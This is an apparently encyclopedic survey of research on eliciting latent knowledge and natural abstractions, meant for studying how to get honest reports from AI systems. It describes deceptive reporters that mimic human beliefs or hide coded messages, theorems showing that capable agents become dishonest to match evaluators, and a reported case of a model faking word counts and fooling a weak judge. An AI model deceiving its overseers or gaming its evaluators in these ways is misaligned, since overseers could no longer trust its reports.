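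"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" asks for less than Arbital's diamond maximizer problem did. The diamond maximizer needed a goal that would still make sense after the agent had rebuilt much of the world, so the exact definition of carbon mattered. A narrow reporter only has to report that the diamond is gone. This avoids many of the questions about values that MIRI had been unable to separate from the technical problem. The examples in which training fails are also harder to dismiss, because nobody disputes the right answer.

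The move from a learning agent to a single trained predictor may be mostly a matter of framing, but it gives researchers a training process they can alter by adding examples, changing the loss, or limiting what the reporter can compute. De Blanc and the designers of AIXI-atomic had no such process to work with.

Christiano and colleagues are also less inclined to assume that the predictor contains anything people would call a world model. This is one reason they work on ELK as a whole, although most of the report is about Bayes nets. They admit that they cannot say in general what the direct translator's functions should compute, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human net. De Blanc gave a similar reason for expecting two models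 of the same world to resemble each other. But a network that predicts from a tangle of correlations might have no part that corresponds to the diamond, and it would then be unclear what to translate. They can postpone this question because they have no training strategy that is sure to find the right translation even in simple cases, such as the Game of Life, where they know what it is.

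## 2021 to 2026: attempts to train an honest reporter, and a proof of their limits

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every training question, but they reach those answers in different ways. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would fall more heavily on the human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would. Training would then minimise

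$$L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda R$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the error on the training questions, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same error, so training prefers whichever has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues described five penalties, and for each they found a possible world in which it could favour a dishonest reporter.

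### Penalties on the reporter

The simplest idea is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a way to reason with it, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A translator for one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds, needs even less. But the translator can still be larger than the simulator, as in the Game of Life example. If the predictor tracks physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects, before it can count the people in a room. Christiano and colleagues concede that the number of such layers is limited, because the physical world has finite complexity.

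A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The human simulator must reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up work that the predictor has already done. But looking something up in a predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes may mean reading a great many of them, while simulating a person takes the same amount of computation however large the predictor is. The penalty could still favor the translator if the training questions required such hard inference that reusing the predictor's work was the fastest way to answer them. Hard questions about the contents of an encrypted message would not help, because neither reporter could answer them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might construct a suitable set of questions, and they found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones.

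They also considered penalizing a reporter for the computation used to produce each activation it reads, as well as for its own computation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe.

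A more careful robber tampers with the camera first, so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty favors it, and the reporter then misses the theft.

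A direct translator is also specific to one predictor. It might tell whether the diamond is there by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless with a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the nodes that represent the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and making a quick spot check against it before each answer. It simulates a human if the predictor matches and outputs nonsense if it doesn't, so it works with exactly one predictor.

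Storing that description takes parameters, which a complexity penalty would count. But a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, as when billions of simulated atoms all obey the same few laws. Christiano and colleagues noted, however, that a good predictor must also describe how the world starts out, including everything it has learned about human psychology, and that this description can't be short. They doubted that this would rescue the penalty but did not consider the question settled.

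### A test for suspicious correlations

Trainers could also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. If two situations are almost identical and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where a person could see it, it is probably a human simulator. To pass such tests, a bad reporter would have to make each answer consistent with its answers to exponentially many other possible inputs, without seeing those inputs. Answering honestly might be the easiest way to do that.

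In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault has a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber from taking the diamond and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some action sequences have a feature $X$, such as repeatedly reading the same location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and so raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent. People can notice $X$ but don't think it matters, so their estimate stays at 1 percent. Given $X$, the predictor assigns about a 50 percent chance to the diamond appearing safe, while people assign about 2 percent.

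The human simulator takes the predictor's forecast of the video and explains it as a person would. If the diamond appears safe, a person thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so each gets about half of the 50 percent. The person seldom supposes that both happened, because either one is enough to explain the video:

$$P(\text{both})\approx 0.5\times\frac{0.01\times 0.01}{0.01+0.01-0.0001}\approx 0.0025$$

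The direct translator simply reports the predictor's own probabilities:

| Given $X$ | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera has been tampered with | 25% | 49% |
| The diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6.25% | 0.49% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent for the human simulator's "both", which covers only the cases where the diamond appears safe.) The human simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although nothing in the predictor's model connects them. Trainers could penalise that pattern. The two might really be somewhat negatively correlated, for instance if the SmartVault had the resources for only one of them. Even then, the human simulator's answers would make the negative correlation look stronger than it is whenever the predictor expects the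 diamond to appear safe more often than people expect.

A bad reporter could cheat by starting from the human simulator's answers and adjusting them to push such correlations the other way, without changing what the answers imply about the video. To do this, it would need to know where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same mistakes, and using it would take almost no computation compared with a predictor $10^{12}$ times as large. The adjusted answers might even look more consistent than the direct translator's. Christiano and colleagues considered their general argument against consistency checks far from conclusive, and thought that some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

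If they had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. They think a reporter that fails on new cases will most likely fail by answering as a person would, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms.

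### The ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better training strategies. Its call for entries, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, acknowledged that ARC could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of. The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each (*ELK prize results*, 2022). To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then published new counterexamples. It had already considered most of the approaches, and had underestimated how many entrants would arrive at the same ones.

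Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring that the reporter's answers change only slightly when the situation changes only slightly. In one imagined series of robberies, a screen goes up in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The events in the room have hardly changed since the ninth robbery, so the direct translator's answers hardly change, but the human simulator switches from reporting that the diamond is missing to reporting that it is safe. Trainers could penalise such jumps, but they would need to tell when the situation had changed only slightly, which ARC calls the core challenge for this approach. The simplest test would be whether the predictor's activations were close. ARC's counterexample is a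 predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes the stored text very little but can completely change the situation it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The direct translator's answers should help that AI because they carry information about what really happened. But a reporter could also pass information in code, through its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few answers and checking that the answers were consistent. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide a code in its answers about things people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Trainers can leave out questions about the moon, but people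 also can't check whether someone has tampered with the camera.

Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter with hypothetical changes. Trainers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turned the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". They would then rerun the later parts of the prediction and check whether the reporter's other answers were plausible. In ARC's counterexample, the bad reporter monitors one small part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human answering the question. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical change and simulates a human answering questions about that change instead. Altering the small part is then the smallest change available, so the trainers' procedure selects it.

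Several winners, among them Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The direct translator might be the simplest reporter for a very simple predictor, and a small update might then keep the reporter honest at each step. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest, because becoming dishonest would take a larger change. The approach runs into difficulty when a predictor starts to predict in a new way, for example by tracking individual cells in the Game of Life instead of whole objects. The translator then needs a completely new set of definitions, even if the new method has little influence on the predictions at first. Adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler, and the reporter's honesty would then depend on how the predictor stores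 a fact.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among those who proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would keep enough to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct what a person would see. ARC replied that, in principle, the most efficient compression would use a human simulator to decide what to keep, and would therefore copy human mistakes. ARC was less sure of this reply than of its others. The most direct way to compute that compression involves listing every possible world, and ARC did not know whether a practical shortcut exists.

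### Would a solution have to know human values?

ARC had also asked for comments on ontology identification. One argument from 2022 is about what else an automatic method could do if it solved this problem. The method takes a predictor and a set of easy cases, which people can label without error, and returns a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes, the diamond is safe" when the diamond isn't safe, though it may wrongly answer "no". It must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, or it would add nothing to the labels.

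Someone could then use the method repeatedly. If $B_k$ is the set of cases with a trustworthy "yes" after $k$ rounds, and $R_{k+1}$ is the set where the next reporter answers "yes", then

$$B_{k+1}=B_k\cup R_{k+1}$$

contains only correct answers too, so the new cases can join the training data. Each round may need a new predictor, perhaps trained on different sensors. As long as suitable predictors can be found, the process has no reason to stop until it has settled every case. The argument does not prove that it would get that far.

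Some of those cases would be very strange. Suppose a machine turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A method that decides whether this dog is "healthy" must account for why mirroring matters for a dog when moving or rotating it does not, and why the owner of a diamond would not mind if it were mirrored. This depends on what people value about dogs and diamonds. A method that stops before reaching such cases needs the same information to determine where to stop. Yet the labels covered only factual questions about easy cases, so it is unclear where that information could have come from. This is an informal argument, without a formal proof, that no method could learn from a limited set of easy cases either to judge such strange cases correctly or to stop before them.

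One reader replied that the reporter doesn't need an answer for every case. It could label the mirrored dog ambiguous, and a planner could choose plans whose results are clear. Another objected that the argument starts with cases that have an objective answer but ends with cases where the meaning of the question depends on someone's values. In this reader's view, assuming that suitable predictors can always be found for this larger set means assuming most of the surprising conclusion. A third suggested that the easy cases might settle many others under fairly weak assumptions, and that the process could stop there.

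These replies are convincing for the narrow problem that Christiano and colleagues set, because deciding whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake raises no question about values. The claim that a reporter could recognise ambiguous cases by itself is less convincing, because someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog.

### Honesty, truthfulness and the evaluator

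Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes the tie between the two reporters. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which measure how well the agent does. The arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it makes that decision. One diagram describes the real environment, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes the agent's beliefs about it.

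Suppose someone asks for the value of a variable $Y$ and the agent answers $y$. The answer is truthful if $y$ is the real value. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the agent's beliefs, given its observations $o$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y}\mid o)\quad\text{for every }\hat{y}$$

A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time is honest but not truthful when repeating one of their mistakes. A referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes can also be honest but mistaken, even if the linesmen are always right. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to work out the answer. Rewarding such an agent for true answers should therefore also reward honesty, but someone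 has to judge which answers are true.

In the paper's main example, an agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it agrees with the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator believes is correct. The term extends the idea of a human simulator to evaluators that may not be human.

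Their Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that for some question, given what the agent can observe, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If 90 percent of programs with a certain pattern are broken but the engineer approves 70 percent of them, the agent gets more reward by answering "correct", even though it believes that such a program is probably broken. The theorem states that every robustly capable agent, meaning one that chooses the best policy under each set of conditions considered, is then dishonest. This follows because the best policy is to match the engineer, and an agent this capable has an accurate enough model to know that the engineer is wrong. Random mistakes do less harm, because if the engineer misjudges one program in ten and nobody can predict which, the true answer is still the most likely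 to be rewarded.

In Theorem 5.2, the engineer labels every training program correctly but would misjudge some programs outside the training set, such as ones written to hide a subtle fault. The goal of giving the most probable answer and the goal of matching the engineer have exactly the same best policies during training, so an agent with either goal earns the highest possible reward. On the programs with hidden faults, the two goals require different answers. If the training strategy does not favor one equally capable agent over another, it may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, which matches the engineer, even though every training label was correct.

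The word "may" matters because the theorem doesn't give a probability. A strategy also counts as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. Gradient descent might produce honest agents every time, and the theorem would still apply until someone found a reason to expect this. The theorem therefore supports the worry behind the 2021 report more than it adds to it. It is useful because it shows that a solution needs some reason for training to produce one rather than the other of two agents that behave identically. The penalties on reporters were one attempt to supply such a reason, and methods that read a network's activations are another, so the theorem doesn't rule out either.

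Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This excludes ontology mismatch, the problem de Blanc and MIRI started from. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent's model has no variable for diamonds, their definition does not specify what an honest answer about a diamond would be. Their impossibility result shows that honesty can fail even when the agent and the developers share the same variables.

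### Training under evaluators of different quality

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling a model what kind of evaluator it faces and later asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. The paper tested this on two small language models.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts and generated responses from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One group of models was trained with the correct position as a label, another with shuffled labels, and a third with none. The researchers then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs, each raising one political topic from opposite sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two responses were even-handed. When given the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, the models trained with correct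 labels were even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for those trained without labels and 49.4 percent for those trained with shuffled ones. The original model scored 82.0 percent before this training, although it refused to answer more often. The correct labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness.

The other experiment is closer to ELK because the questions have right answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's proposed answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The model earned 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting one, where $s$ represents how easily the evaluator is swayed. During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label gave the model the value of $s$. When the researchers then set the label to zero, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9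 percent for models trained without labels and 47.4 percent before training. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the label well, but in the other three it remained about as agreeable as before.

During the prize contest, ARC had considered a similar approach: training on a series of ever more careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. ARC expected the model to learn how each kind of evaluator produced the training labels, and to behave badly for a kind that could never have produced any. The addition experiment is a mild test of this objection. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the model had seen evaluators who rewarded the truth. The researchers also knew exactly how each evaluator was flawed and could label it accordingly, which nobody could do for an engineer who overlooks a fault that no person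 has ever noticed.

### Training a model to confess

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that the model gives a main answer, which training scores for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and then a separate confession, which training scores only for honesty. Admitting to cheating never counts against the model and can increase its reward. The confession covers how well the model followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers mixed this training into ordinary reinforcement learning, using it 25 percent of the time.

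The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a task in which the model had to meet certain word counts. It put numbers such as "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without counting correctly, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. During training, the model became better at fooling a weak judge with its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations.

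Scoring the confession separately from the main answer removes one reason for a model to hide what it did, because confessing can't lower the main answer's score. But someone must still judge whether the confession is honest. This is easy if the judge only has to count the words in a sentence, whereas nobody watching the SmartVault can tell whether a perfect fake has replaced the diamond. If the judge makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, then by the reasoning of Theorem 5.1 the model earns the most reward by giving the confession the judge would believe.

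## 2021 to 2026: the hypothesis that different minds share the same concepts

Friedl and colleagues assumed that an agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, this may be roughly true even if no one designs the agent that way. John Wentworth developed the hypothesis after describing the pointers problem, which is that people value things that exist only as variables in their own world models. He divided the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

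Wentworth expects the physical world to abstract well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. For example, a gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. He also claims that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

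The main reason to expect different minds to share the same concepts is chaos. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their starting positions soon grows until the starting positions are useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so a predictor that can't track every collision has to work with those. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, pointed out that a cleverer predictor would not find a better quantity than energy unless it could simulate the box perfectly. Trees and diamonds aren't strictly conserved in this way, so the hypothesis depends on whether a weaker form of the argument applies to them.

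If all three claims hold, the predictor in the SmartVault will contain something close to the human concept of a diamond, and researchers could define that concept precisely enough to look for it. Wentworth's long-term aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. The direct translator might also be simpler, because its rules could be much shorter if the predictor's variables already matched human ones. That would make an honest reporter more likely but wouldn't guarantee one, because both reporters would still give the same answers in training.

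In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's theory, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out that whether AI systems share human concepts by default also affects which research is worth doing. If they don't, researchers may need to put more effort into making them use such concepts. Wentworth thought it at least 85 percent likely that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure that human values themselves are.

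### When a translation must exist

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make the same predictions while having completely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when two agents can be sure of translating between their concepts despite such differences.

Their agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two separate chunks of gas in a container. They have learned different models, $M^A$ and $M^B$, with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe:

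$$P(X_1,X_2\mid M^A)=P(X_1,X_2\mid M^B)$$

Each agent's latent also accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once its value $\lambda$ is known, one part carries no further information about the other:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A latent meets a second condition, redundancy, if either part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent meets both conditions.

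The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to meeting both conditions. It is redundant because any chunk with enough particles gives a precise estimate of it. It also mediates, because chaos makes the detailed motions in distant chunks nearly independent once the temperature is known. A complete list of every particle's position and speed would mediate too, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from one chunk. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees is redundant but doesn't mediate, because even after learning the answer, finding that one chunk is very hot still suggests that the other is too.

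The paper's main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, and fix the value of Bob's. The two parts are now independent. If Alice's latent could still take more than one value, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ would vary independently, like two coins, and would sometimes disagree. But they always agree, since both are equal to Alice's latent. Fixing Bob's latent must therefore fix Alice's. In symbols,

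$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)=I\big(f_1(X_1);f_2(X_2)\mid\Lambda^B\big)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^B)=0$$

where the entropy $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits and the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the two parts still share once Bob's latent is known, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the uncertainties about Alice's latent that remain after seeing each part alone.

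A second theorem answers the question about translation by showing that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it by the first theorem. To prove the converse, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob might use $X_1$ as his latent, which is allowed because $X_1$, once known, can't reveal anything more about $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob might also have used $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, which makes it redundant. If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's.

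The guarantee has to hold for every possible Bob. A particular Bob may well have a variable for something that is not a natural latent, and Alice could still translate it. The converse also relies on a Bob who uses raw data as a concept, which few useful world models would do. A theorem restricted to more realistic models might guarantee translation for more concepts.

### Two thousand coin flips

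Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin of unknown bias. In their example, Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one.

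The two batches can easily have different medians only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in doubt for about 0.06 of the possible biases. In that range, the second batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median, so the average error should be about 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058. If this error is counted for both batches, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so its error is zero, and counting the two errors separately lowers the limit to 0.058 bits.

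Translation works in only one direction here, because someone who thinks in terms of the bias can work out what "mostly heads" means but can't work out the bias from "mostly heads". The median is not a natural latent, because it fails to mediate between the two batches of flips. Among coins that land mostly heads, one with 900 heads in the first batch will probably have about 900 in the second, and one with 600 will probably have about 600.

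The bias is a better candidate, but it doesn't quite fit the strict definition. The two batches give nearly the same estimate of it, but neither determines its exact value. Rounding it would make the batches agree more often, but the coarser the rounding, the more the batches still have in common once the rounded value is known. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, which allows for this uncertainty but gives weaker guarantees. When they published the 2025 version, they announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does an approximate strict one. They withdrew the proof after it turned out to have a fatal flaw, so it is still unknown how many of the looser cases the stricter theorems cover.

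### The diamond under two cameras

The average error can be small even when the error is large in the cases that matter most for eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose the guarded room has two cameras. As before, the diamond is there with probability 0.9, and a photograph independently covers each lens with probability 0.05. Alice's latent is whether the diamond is there. It mediates exactly between the two images, and each image determines it to within 0.045 bits, a smaller error than in the coin example. By this measure, the diamond's presence is a good approximate natural latent.

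Suppose that Bob's latent is the first camera's image. This also mediates, so the theorem applies, and the image determines whether the diamond is there to within 0.045 bits. The best translation is "the diamond is there if the image shows one", which is also how a human simulator would answer. It fails only when the diamond is gone and a photograph covers the lens, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. But the approximate theorem guarantees a translation that is right on average, under probabilities that both agents accept, so a program that searches for plans whose videos look good could make this failure common.

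### Agreement, and cases with no natural latent

Alice and Bob need to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and can disagree about everything else. A concept can therefore survive a scientific revolution wherever the old theory still predicts correctly. The temperature goal that opened de Blanc's paper may be an example. For an ordinary gas, quantum and classical physics predict nearly the same relation between thermometer readings in separate places. Any model that explains this relation, even one without atoms, must contain variables from which the agent can work out the temperature.

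The theorem doesn't apply to de Blanc's corridor, because the old and new models disagree about what the agent will see. An agent at the left end expects to reach the right end in three steps if it believes the corridor has four squares, and in four steps if it believes there are five. The SmartVault is more like the corridor, because the predictor is worth building only if it forecasts better than its owner does. The predictor and the owner are likely to disagree most about plans that the owner can't follow, which are the plans for which the owner needs a translation.

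Wentworth and Lorell also point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if the same value can be computed from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that value. Suppose two sensors each report "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time, and agree in 90 percent of cases. All four combinations of readings can occur, so the only value that can be computed with certainty from either sensor is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the sensors usually agree. The first reading is also a poor approximate latent, because knowing it still leaves 0.47 of the second sensor's 1 bit of uncertainty.

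The paper's more promising examples are approximate and come from systems where something stays fixed while everything else is scrambled. The researcher must still divide the system sensibly, because the error bound grows with the number of parts. For example, it is better to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations.

### Organising knowledge for use

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives a similar guarantee, but starts from the question of how to store knowledge so that it is easy to use. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, without counting the clerk's effort in working out the answers.

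Suppose, for illustration, that a question about fluid mechanics and one about population dynamics each need ten pages, and that six of those pages explain the same differential equations. There are three obvious ways to arrange the notebooks:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete notebooks | 10 | 20 |
| One merged notebook | 14 | 14 |
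| A shared notebook of six pages and two of four pages | 10 | 14 |

Ordinary compression minimizes only the total length, so it gives no reason to prefer the last arrangement to the merged notebook, but condensation gives one because different visitors ask different questions. The shared notebook on differential equations then represents a concept that belongs to both subjects.

In the probabilistic version, latent variables replace notebooks and entropy replaces pages. A condensation is perfect if, for any set of questions, the total entropy of the latents needed to answer them equals the joint entropy of the answers, the lowest possible. Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same data perfectly, each person's latents are functions of the other's. Recovering one latent may require combining the other person's latent that has the same tags with those that have additional tags.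 A weaker result holds for nearly perfect condensations, though part of a concept may then end up in neighbouring ones.

The agreement theorem for natural latents follows as a special case with one shared notebook. Condensation can describe a world model with many concepts, each shared by a different group of things. It still relies on redundancy, because in a perfect condensation any one answer that depends on a latent must alone determine that latent. It also requires a list of questions, and two agents with different interests may start from different lists. Demski still prefers starting from questions to starting from observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them.

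A model can predict well without being a good condensation. Suppose 36 points fall into four clusters. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words, fetches the least possible information to answer a question about all 36. But to answer a question about the last point alone, it has to fetch almost everything it stores. A model with a variable for each cluster's centre needs to fetch much less for such questions. Both models could predict the data equally well, so training a network to predict doesn't guarantee that Eisenstat's theorem will apply to it.

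### Criticism of the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote before these theorems appeared, and some of their objections no longer apply in full. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, an early result, any piece of information passed along a chain of variables is eventually either perfectly conserved or completely lost as the chain gets longer. Chan and colleagues supplied a formal proof, but objected that most concepts matter only at limited distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy.

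Soares raised a similar objection in 2023 to another of Wentworth's theorems, which holds only for infinitely many variables. The world contains finitely many windows, so the theorem couldn't explain the concept of a window. Wentworth agreed that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. The 2025 theorems largely answer this objection, since they need only two observables and include explicit error bounds.

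Wentworth and Lorell's results don't meet the objection about encoding. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and cryptography depends on them. If one agent stores $x$ and another stores a scrambled version $f(x)$, the two have the same information, yet the second may never be able to recover $x$. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not that anyone could compute that function. This matters for ELK because a direct translator has to be short and fast enough for training to find it. Wentworth accepted the criticism and said in 2023 that it had become his main focus.

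Chan and colleagues also showed that the result can depend on how someone describes a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives minds a strong reason to divide the world into local patches instead of using variables that combine distant ones. The critics doubted that this would settle the question, because physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass.

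Wentworth had called the claim that the world has small summaries "basically proven". Chan and colleagues replied that no theorem yet addressed the size of the summaries, and Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. They also pointed out that no theorem showed that minds would learn natural abstractions. The 2025 paper offers only an informal argument that they would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between observations, so a system that can pass only limited information from one stage to the next should tend to use it.

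Soares found a related gap in a theorem that Wentworth hoped would explain why simple summaries are so common. The theorem showed that data with a small summary must follow a simple kind of probability distribution, but it assumed that the small summary existed, which was what Soares wanted explained. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. He had also tried to connect the theorem to redundant information, but he later found that his proof was wrong and thought there was an 80 percent chance that the claim was false.

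A more fundamental doubt is whether requiring abstractions to be natural narrows the choice enough. Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a very large number of abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used. Readers of Wentworth's post gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by picturing a reference island moving against the stars, even if no such island exists. Some Western anthropologists mistook the island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found bird's-eye maps just as hard to understand. Another reader thought "tree" was a better candidate for a shared concept than "justice", which probably depends on people's social instincts and evolutionary history.

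Wentworth claims that the possible concepts are well separated, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. This would explain how children learn a word from a few examples. If the same were true of AI systems, a few examples could be enough to identify a concept that a system already had. But Wentworth doesn't claim that every mind uses every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. His claim would not help if an AI system used a concept that people lack, or did not use one of theirs.

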